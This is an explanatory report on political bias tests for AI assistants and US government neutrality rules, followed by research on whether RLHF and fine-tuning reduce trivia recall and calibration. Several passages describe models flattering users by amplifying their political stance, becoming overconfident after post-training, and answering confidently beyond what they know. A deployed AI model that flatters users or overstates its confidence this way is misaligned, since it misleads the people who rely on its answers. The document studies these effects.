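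Hagendorff writes that models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no instructions to honour authority or tradition. But one of the traits Anthropic has used in training since early 2024 is to "acknowledge and respect the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive viewpoints. Respecting tradition is weaker than deferring to it, but the example shows that a company can aim for harmlessness and still train its model to take a conservative value seriously.

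He compares governments using ethical theories that prioritize reducing harm and distributing resources fairly, and a theory that prioritized property rights might rank them differently. The studies he cites are also largely correlational, so they can't show that left-wing policy caused the better outcomes.

The honesty argument is stronger. If a false claim is popular with one party, a model that corrects it will disagree with that party more often, and the developer shouldn't hide this. But which party the model disagrees with more depends on which false claims are popular with each, and that can change. The argument also applies only to questions of fact, such as whether the climate is warming, and not to questions that facts alone can't settle, such as how heavily to tax petrol.

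Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained on true statements leaned left. Hagendorff cites this finding and suggests that the likely reason is scientific consensus on subjects like climate. Such consensus could explain the results on renewable energy but not those on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values.

He also attributes the lean mainly to post-training, but Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way. These objections still leave a more modest conclusion, that developers cannot define harm without taking some moral position and that a truthful model will not end up exactly halfway between two parties. Neither point implies that the model must favour bigger government.

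### How developers test for bias

OpenAI and Anthropic say they want politically neutral assistants, and each published a test in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from US party platforms and cultural debates. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt includes the phrase "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

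GPT-5 Thinking then grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for only one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced more, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones. A reward that favoured both agreement with the user and left-leaning answers would produce that pattern, but the test cannot show that this is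 the cause.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because the estimate covers all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in a thousand touched on politics, a tenth of the political answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be only 0.01%.

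The standard behind the test comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under the principle "Seeking the Truth Together", OpenAI commits to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the model should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user in some direction. The update, last revised in October, gives no new bias scores.

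Anthropic's test of paired requests, on which most of the leading models scored around 95% for even-handedness, also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 35%, Grok 4 34% and Llama 4 31%. A higher figure isn't obviously better. A student who asks for the strongest case against bigger government may not want counterarguments included. Anthropic also wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support, and too many caveats could make that harder.

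The 2026 scores were about the same, at 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The same update names three outside organizations that are reviewing how Anthropic's models handle free expression, including political conversations. Differences of a point or two in these scores mean little, because in a similar exercise with human graders, Anthropic found only 85% agreement about which pairs were even-handed. Anthropic's own grader and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

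An outside test gave very different results. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media), reports a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments.

These models were newer than those in the companies' published tests, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Both could be correct even for a single model, because Anthropic's paired test mostly measures steerability rather than the model's default view.

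### What the US government asks for

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two conditions that apply only to models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

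One of the order's examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Almost anyone would call that an error. The order's account of DEI is much broader and includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, but the order names no right-wing dogma.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. The December memo repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out "such as DEI". Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests. The memo suggests testing models with pairs of political prompts, as Anthropic does, but sets no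 passing score. It expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

Agencies have since gone in different directions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, first drafted a contract clause that named DEI as a prohibited dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the draft gave no standard for separating "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure, and that the government could test models against undisclosed benchmarks. A company's check for racial bias in its model might itself count as ideological.

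Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the final clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, is much milder. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" is gone from most of the text, which the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman took as a sign of how unworkable the requirement was. But the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked.

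The Pentagon followed the order more closely. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that gives buyers standard contract language for enforcing both principles. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase.

### Where the definitions conflict

A model can satisfy one of these standards and fail another. The table applies three of them to the same four kinds of behaviour.

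| Behaviour | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's standards | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving its own view on abortion when asked | Biased | Contrary to Claude's trained traits | Arguably allowed, since the user prompted it |
| Writing a one-sided essay on request | Not biased | Even-handed if the other side's essay is as good | Allowed, since the user prompted it |
| Leaning left by default because of web text | Biased if the answer omits a legitimate view | May not show up in paired requests | Not "intentionally" encoded, but perhaps not "neutral" either |
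| Refusing all political questions | Biased without a valid reason | Counted as refusals | Not addressed |

The order's treatment of intention matters because part of the lean probably comes from pretraining. A developer could truthfully say that it never chose to favour bigger government, even if its model does. The order also tells officials to let vendors meet its transparency requirement by publishing documents such as the system prompt. A vendor could therefore disclose a political slant that OpenAI's test would still penalize in every answer.

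None of the three standards requires a wide range of answers. OpenAI wants a model's objectivity to stay the same no matter how the user slants the question. Its grader would mark down most answers from a model that took sides in proportion to public opinion. The developers have in effect chosen Overton pluralism, which puts the balance inside each answer, over distributional pluralism. Less varied output on political questions can therefore be a sign that training worked as they intended.

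Someone still has to decide which views belong in the balanced answer. OpenAI's test requires several viewpoints only where they are "legitimate", and its own reference answers guide the grader. The executive order has a similar problem, because its two principles can conflict. If a federal employee asks why equally qualified job applicants with different names get different numbers of interviews, a truthful answer would probably have to discuss unconscious bias as one possible explanation. The order lists that concept as part of DEI.

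## Did RLHF lower trivia scores?

Trivia should be the easiest part of the critique to check, because hardly anyone disagrees about facts like the capital of Burkina Faso, whereas people can disagree about what belongs in a truthful answer on hiring. But a trivia score also depends on how the questions are asked and the answers marked, and post-training changes how a model phrases things whether or not it changes what the model knows.

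### How a correct answer can score zero

The claim that RLHF weakens recall rests mainly on results from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions published in 2017. It was originally a reading test with documents that contained the answers, but researchers leave the documents out to test closed-book recall. Bai and colleagues quote one of its questions, "Which musical featured the song 'The Street Where You Live'?"

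Testers often use few-shot prompting to get base models to answer, which means putting several solved examples before the real question. After five questions with two- or three-word answers, a base model will usually continue the pattern. A zero-shot test gives no examples.

The traditional marking rule is exact match. A program ignores capital letters, punctuation and words like "the", then compares the whole reply with a list of accepted answers. It would mark "My Fair Lady" correct but "That song comes from My Fair Lady, the musical about Eliza Doolittle" wrong, because the full sentence isn't on the list. The list can also contain wrong answers. For this question it includes "Enry Iggins", Eliza's pronunciation of another character's name, so a model could get the mark without naming a musical.

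Suppose a base model and the assistant built from it both correctly answer the same 60 of 100 trivia questions. The base model always replies in a few words, while the assistant writes a full sentence one time in ten. Exact-match scoring marks those full sentences wrong, so the base model scores 60 and the assistant scores 54. A more lenient rule that accepts any reply containing the correct answer would give both 60, but it would also accept "It was Oklahoma!, not My Fair Lady" when the correct answer is My Fair Lady. Some recent studies avoid both problems by having another language model grade the replies.

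### The exception in Anthropic's results

The trivia claim comes from Bai and colleagues' comparison of base and RLHF models on seven standard tests. The smaller models scored lower on a wide range of the tests after RLHF. The two largest, with about 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, scored higher on every test except TriviaQA. Bai and colleagues plotted the scores, but their summary doesn't give the size of the TriviaQA gap.

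TriviaQA, the only one of the seven tests on which RLHF did not help, was also the only one that required a model to produce a fact from memory. Five of the others are multiple choice, and the sixth asks for the last word of a passage, which the model can often work out from the rest of the text.

The same models improved on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and on TruthfulQA, the quiz about misconceptions. They could still recognize correct answers on a list, despite whatever held back their TriviaQA scores.

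Bai and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about all such results. Training narrows a model's output, so the model may rarely give any of the valid answers in a rigidly formatted test. They had this problem when they tried to measure gender bias. Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so comparing "father" with "mother" would have measured mostly noise.

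Answering with only "My Fair Lady" may be just as unusual for a model that has learned to hold conversations, especially since Anthropic trained with a β of only 0.001. This is a plausible explanation for the TriviaQA result, but Bai and colleagues did not test it, which they could have done by having people grade a sample of the answers.

Their other results suggest that format mattered. On average, the large RLHF models beat the base models in zero-shot tests but only matched them in few-shot tests. A few solved examples seem to have taught the base models most of what the others had learned from RLHF about answering test questions. RLHF also improved the large models at programming, but giving the base model a good prompt worked slightly better.

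The decline in small models may be partly due to how Anthropic collected its data. The raters had been talking to 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller models were trained on conversations unlike the ones they would produce. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

The forum post *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites the Anthropic results as evidence that RLHF makes large models more capable, and notes that all the leading labs have adopted it. This adoption is good evidence that RLHF makes models more useful, but little evidence about its effect on trivia scores, because a company would accept a slightly lower score in return for an assistant that does what people ask.

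### The alignment tax in reading and translation

InstructGPT's alignment tax consisted of lower scores than GPT-3's on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues, and on translation from French to English. To mix text prediction back into the reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues added this term to the objective:

γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets how much weight training gives to still predicting such text well. The extra term reduced the drops in score on all of these tests. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still lower on reading and translation. Raising β instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward more and never fully restored the reading scores.

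In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the losses as they developed in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, then trained it further on Anthropic's preference data. In their main experiments, the model generated several answers to each prompt, and they trained it to imitate the one a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the process.

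As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense and science questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who stopped early could have reported a gain. Lin and colleagues measured every drop against the fine-tuned model, not the base model, so their results are better evidence about the reward stage than Anthropic's, which cover all training after pretraining.

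Neither study shows that RLHF makes a model forget facts. SQuAD and DROP supply the passage each question is about, and a translation test supplies the sentence to translate, so a model can get worse at these tasks without forgetting facts. The multiple-choice science questions come closer to testing recall because they require some knowledge, but the model picks from listed answers instead of recalling one unaided. People who cite the alignment tax as proof that models lose trivia knowledge are mostly citing losses in other skills.

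### Averaging the weights before and after training

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to reduce these losses, and one of the simplest gave the best overall trade-off. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If θ₀ is the set of weights before RLHF and θ is the set afterwards, weight averaging builds a new model from

(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

With α = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. The method needs no further training. It can work because the two models share a starting point and their weights are still close, so the weights in between still form a working model.

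Averaging kept more of the old abilities for a given reward than a stronger KL penalty did. It also beat OpenAI's earlier method, replaying old training text, on translation and common-sense questions, but not on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues replayed about 400 million tokens, four times the amount of RLHF data but about 0.03% of the text OpenLLaMA was originally trained on. Many skills may hardly have appeared in such a small sample.

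Post-training can damage calibration as well as accuracy. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right 70% of the time on answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured calibration by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. A score of 0 is perfect.

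One study compared seven base models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with their finished assistants on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Accuracy rose in three cases and fell in four, never by more than three points. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose in all seven, from between 0.02 and 0.07 in the base models to between 0.33 and 0.66 in the assistants. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B was right about 40% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.53. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%. A model like that would state its guesses on trivia as firmly as the facts it knows.

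Hu and colleagues then averaged each assistant with its base model. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 3 12B. The instruction test checks whether a model's output meets requirements such as a minimum word count. A higher safety score means less toxic text.

| Assistant's share of the weights | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction test | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
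| 0% (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 40% | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% (assistant) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The 40% mixture is more accurate than either parent model and removes more than half of the assistant's calibration error, and making it takes almost no compute. But it follows instructions only about half as well as the assistant and is no safer than the base model. At 90%, the model follows instructions almost as well as the assistant but loses much of the effect of its safety training, which few companies would accept for a gain of 1.6 points on a knowledge test.

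The study shows that part of the damage is reversible. It did not include an open-answer trivia test, and because its "before" and "after" models differ by all of post-training, it can't show which stage caused the damage.

### Trivia scores at each stage of newer models

The Allen Institute for AI has published scores for each training stage of two open model families. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes models built from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, while *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models the institute trained from scratch. Both projects tested their models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure people, places and works. The last column shows scores for the finished models, after reinforcement learning.

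| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |

The scores are comparable only within a row or a model family, because the Tülu tests included solved examples, while the Olmo tests included none and let the models reason before answering.

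Five of the seven models finished below their SFT score, but two of those fell by only 0.2 points and none by more than 2.4. The remaining two models finished higher, so there was no general collapse in recall after SFT. DPO raised every Olmo model's score by about four or five points and lowered one Tülu model's score by 2.3.

Reinforcement learning lowered the scores of all four Olmo models, by between 1.0 and 6.6 points. These drops are unlikely to be noise from the test, since repeated runs of the same model usually differed by only about 0.16 points. This stage of training rewarded mathematics, code, following instructions and general chat, so it would seldom have rewarded recalling an obscure fact. Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model for about three times as long lowered its score by only one more point.

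Wordiness probably doesn't explain the Olmo changes, because PopQA's creators accept any reply that contains a correct answer, and the Olmo team appears to have done the same. Caution might explain some of them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested the same stages of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B on longer factual writing. DPO increased both the number of claims supported by sources and the number of refusals, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims that were supported. A model that leaves out claims it is unsure of would make fewer errors in an essay but score lower on a quiz about obscure subjects.

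These results don't repeat the 2022 comparison, because the tables omit the base models and neither family went through RLHF in the strict sense.

Large gaps between base models and their fine-tuned versions still appear in newer work, but RLHF is not always involved. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, SFT alone cut a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA from 63.1 to 43.8, although the model could still pick the answers out of a list.

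The closest thing to a recent test of strict RLHF is a comparison that Lambert and colleagues included in their Tülu paper for another purpose. NVIDIA had taken Meta's finished assistant, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and trained it further by reinforcement learning against a reward model of human preferences. When Lambert and colleagues tested both versions on PopQA, a trivia test, Meta's scored 46.4 and NVIDIA's scored 36.4. On AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge picks the better of two answers, Meta's scored 33.4 and NVIDIA's scored 66.1.

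The ten-point drop resembles the 2022 result and has the same weakness, which is that some of it may reflect trouble with format rather than memory. Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in their tables come from models that failed to follow the format of the solved examples or made other repetitive errors, and NVIDIA's model also did worse on a test of following exact instructions. The drop was also measured in only one model, and the Tülu 3 recipe left PopQA scores almost unchanged at two of its three model sizes.

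Different post-training recipes can produce very different trivia scores from the same base model. Meta's 8-billion-parameter assistant scored 20.2 on PopQA, while Tülu 3 8B, built on the same base, scored 29.1. The 70-billion-parameter versions scored within 0.1 points of each other.

### Other reasons for a lower score

A newer assistant can also be worse at trivia than an older one because of its pretraining. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 14.1 on PopQA, while its Olmo 2 predecessor scored 25.5. The 32-billion-parameter versions scored 25.0 and 37.2, respectively. The Olmo team had put more science, mathematics and code into the pretraining data, which they blame for a slight decline in the base models' general knowledge. A slight decline doesn't obviously account for eleven or twelve points, so post-training may have contributed as well, but the lower scores alone don't show that human feedback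 was the cause.

Scores can also overstate recall if a model is allowed to look things up. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 79.3 on SimpleQA, a set of short and very difficult factual questions. But the Olmo team lists SimpleQA as a test of tool use, so that score does not measure closed-book recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of a similar size get about 4 or 5% of the questions right without tools.

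Yang and colleagues also tested rewarding recall directly. They trained three finished assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters on trivia questions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The team removed every test question that relied on a fact from the training questions, so the models could not improve just by memorizing answers. Another language model marked the replies and agreed with human markers on 92% of a sample. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions each model got right.

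| Model | Before | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 64.4 | 69.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9 | 55.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 | 52.4 | 59.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved recall by 6 to 11 points, while DPO improved it by at most 3. On PopQA, reinforcement learning added 5 to 8 points. It did not help on SimpleQA, where the models were so rarely right that there were few correct answers to reward. The models were already assistants before the experiment, so it can't show whether their earlier post-training had weakened their recall.

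Reinforcement learning need not damage recall. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. PPO raised Llama's score on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, from 30.2% to 46.4%. If RLHF lowers a trivia score, the more likely cause is which answers are rewarded. Anthropic's raters, for instance, were not expected to check facts, so a confident wrong answer could be rated as highly as a correct one.

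The marking rule also mattered in training. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, Llama's gain on Natural Questions shrank from 16 points to 2, because the model received no reward for correct answers that were worded differently.

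## Is the missing knowledge erased, or only harder to get out?

If an assistant names Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso less often than its base model did, a trivia score alone can't show whether it has lost the fact. There are at least four possible explanations. Training may have overwritten the fact, so that no prompt can recover it. The fact may still be stored, so that the model picks Ouagadougou from a list or gives it after a few solved examples, but gets the plain question wrong. The model may hedge or decline to answer. Or training examples that went beyond its knowledge may have taught it to answer everything confidently, and it now names Bobo-Dioulasso, the country's second-largest city.

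Only overwriting destroys knowledge, but a right-or-wrong test gives zero whenever the model fails to produce the correct answer, whatever the cause. A wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know" on such a test, so a habit of guessing lowers the score only if the model guesses when it could have recalled the answer.

### Learning facts the model did not have

The example answers used in SFT come from people or other models and may contain facts that the model in training lacks. Researchers had long suspected that imitating such answers teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short questions from the database Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which facts the model could already recall, they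 asked each question with ten different sets of four solved examples and collected 17 answers for each set. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which happened for 36% of the questions.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and it did worse on the test questions the more unknown facts it had been given. A simple formula fitted the results well:

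accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning a set entirely of unknown facts would therefore lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

The damage extended to facts the model had previously recalled reliably. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the easiest test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy could also fall on kinds of question that were not in that data. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could hurt answers about who founded an organization. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned a general pattern of giving answers not grounded in its existing knowledge. They tested only one model, and 50 passes is far more than an assistant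 normally gets. But they report that Meta took the findings into account for Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with the model's existing knowledge.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue instead that fine-tuning overwrites knowledge. They repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models. They tested a small Qwen model on facts it already knew that were not in the fine-tuning data. Its accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned 8,000 new facts. When they trained it only on facts it already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

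To find the cause, the researchers taught the model which countries some invented places are in. Some of the places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. The researchers also tested names that were partly code, and found that accuracy on real places fell more when the new names looked more like real ones. With 10,000 new facts, it fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for the partly coded names, and 10.3 points for the most realistic names.

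They explain this by treating the model's memory as a set of pairs. Each subject has a key, k, which is the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, and each answer has an output direction, u. Learning a new fact with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by about

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. If Bergadena's key resembles Milan's, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece. A random code has a key unlike Milan's, so learning it barely changes where the model places Milan.

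These results rule out the idea that the model simply runs out of room, since learning a million coded facts did little harm. They are weaker evidence against a habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess about things that look like city names without learning to guess about codes, so that habit would also spread to similar names. Kaplan and colleagues also required the model to produce each answer in their tests, and they accept that interference may make a fact harder to retrieve without erasing it.

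Their remedy, *self-distillation*, starts with one pass through known facts only. They freeze a copy of the resulting model, then continue training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well. The drop was much smaller to begin with when the training data was ordinary. Fine-tuning the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca lowered its accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. Interference can therefore do serious damage when the training data contains many new facts, but it does less with general instruction data, which contains fewer.

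### Right on a list, wrong in an open answer

*Knowing but Not Saying* provides the clearest case of a model keeping facts that it fails to produce. The paper fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with the correct option and an explanation as the target answer. Exact-match accuracy on the full TriviaQA test fell from 65.03 to 43.95, but accuracy on MMLU's non-medical subjects, where the model only has to choose from a list, rose slightly from 64.8 to 65.5.

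The researchers examined 300 trivia questions that only the original model had answered correctly. In 77.3% of them, the fine-tuned model's answer was in the wrong format or too wordy. In one example, it began with the right answer and then continued with an explanation, much as it had been trained to do on medical data. When the researchers put four solved examples about other subjects in the prompt, the fine-tuned model got 90% of the 300 right. Those examples couldn't have restored erased facts, so most of the facts must still have been in the model.

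The same pattern is stronger in one of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 3B. Medical training cut its TriviaQA score from 30.6 to 1.0, while its score on the non-medical MMLU questions rose from 66.7 to 67.5. The training is unlikely to have erased nearly all the model's trivia knowledge while slightly improving its score on a general knowledge exam.

This was supervised training on a single subject, so it can't show what RLHF does. But it shows that a 21-point drop on TriviaQA can come mostly from correct answers that the marking rule doesn't recognise. The original gap in Anthropic's RLHF models could have the same cause, though nobody has published a similar breakdown of their answers.

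The proposed remedy, *Recall-Anchored Distillation*, gives the model a second task during the medical training. It reads the opening of a Wikipedia passage and predicts how the passage continues, and a penalty applies if its predictions differ from the original model's:

loss = medical training loss + 1.5 · KL(π ‖ π_base)

This method resembles RLHF's KL penalty, but it applies to ordinary text instead of answers to training prompts. The model doesn't need to see any trivia answers, and the researchers removed passages that contained test answers. The method raised Llama's TriviaQA score from 43.95 to 51.62, recovering about a third of the lost points, without hurting its medical accuracy. Training the model to predict the same Wikipedia text lowered the score to 32.87. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the method recovered almost none of the lost TriviaQA score.

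### How much the largest models store

Large commercial assistants also store many more facts than they can produce on request. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the next detail. To test recall, they asked four questions about the fact without the passage. Two followed the order of the original text, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

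GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the leading models, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning. When reasoning models reasoned before answering, they got right 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without reasoning, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. None of the questions needed several steps of logic, so reasoning probably helped the models recall the facts rather than deduce them.

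Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% it had stored from the most-visited ones. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A test like PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, may therefore make a model seem to have learned less than it has.

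The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of the two prompts that included the passage, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues also compared different models rather than stages of training. They mention post-training as a possible cause of recall failures, but a base model might also struggle with reversed questions.

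### Rewarding only correct answers

If a model has stored a fact but has trouble recalling it, training should be able to improve recall without teaching the fact. Yang and colleagues appear to have done this by training models on trivia questions with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. Recall rose by about 27% in relative terms, averaged over three models and four tests. The average gain is about 36% without SimpleQA, where scores changed by less than a point in either direction.

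To keep facts from the training questions out of the tests, the researchers found the ten most similar training questions for every test question and used a large Qwen model to check the close matches. This removed 511 of 11,313 questions from TriviaQA and 310 of 3,610 from Natural Questions. They also trained on one dataset and tested on another, and the gains carried over except where SimpleQA was involved.

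The improvement on facts absent from the training data suggests that the models got better at using knowledge they already had. To test how easily each model could recall these facts before the training, the researchers took the questions it had got wrong and sampled 128 answers to each from the model as it was then. When none of the 128 was correct, training corrected the answer 6–13% of the time on Natural Questions. When 9 to 16 were correct, it did so about half the time, and when at least 65 were correct, about 84% of the time.

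Yang and colleagues then counted how many tries each model needed to produce a correct answer at least once. After training, one or two tries did as well as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 tries, the difference between the models nearly disappeared. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly moves probability towards correct answers that the model could already give but rarely did. This would also explain why taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model barely helped, since the correct answer was often not the most common one.

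The hardest training questions were the most useful. Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training on an equal number of questions that the model already got right more than half the time produced 31%. During reinforcement learning, repeated sampling eventually produced correct answers to some of the hard questions, and the reward then made those answers more likely.

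This may overstate how much stored knowledge was uncovered. A correct answer among 256 tries can be luck, especially if a question has only a few plausible answers. Yang and colleagues also call their 128-sample measure a practical proxy rather than proof that a fact is stored.

Some of the improvement may also come from how the models phrased their answers. The researchers had people check 100 answers from before the training and 100 from after. The AI judge accepted 45 of the first group and 59 of the second, a gain of 14. The people accepted 56 and 64, a gain of only 8. The samples are small, but the judge rejected more correct answers from before training than from after, so its scores may overstate the gain in recall.

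The models labelled "Base" in the main results table had already been post-trained as assistants, so the 27% also doesn't measure how much knowledge that earlier post-training destroyed.

### Rewards for being liked

Preference training usually rewards the answer a rater likes better, which need not be the more accurate one. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested how this training affects performance on TruthfulQA, a quiz about popular misconceptions. They trained four small models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, first to imitate the answers raters preferred and then with either PPO or DPO. After training, the models were about 25% less accurate on average at picking the true answer from a list of four or five. This appears to be a relative drop, such as from 40% to 30%.

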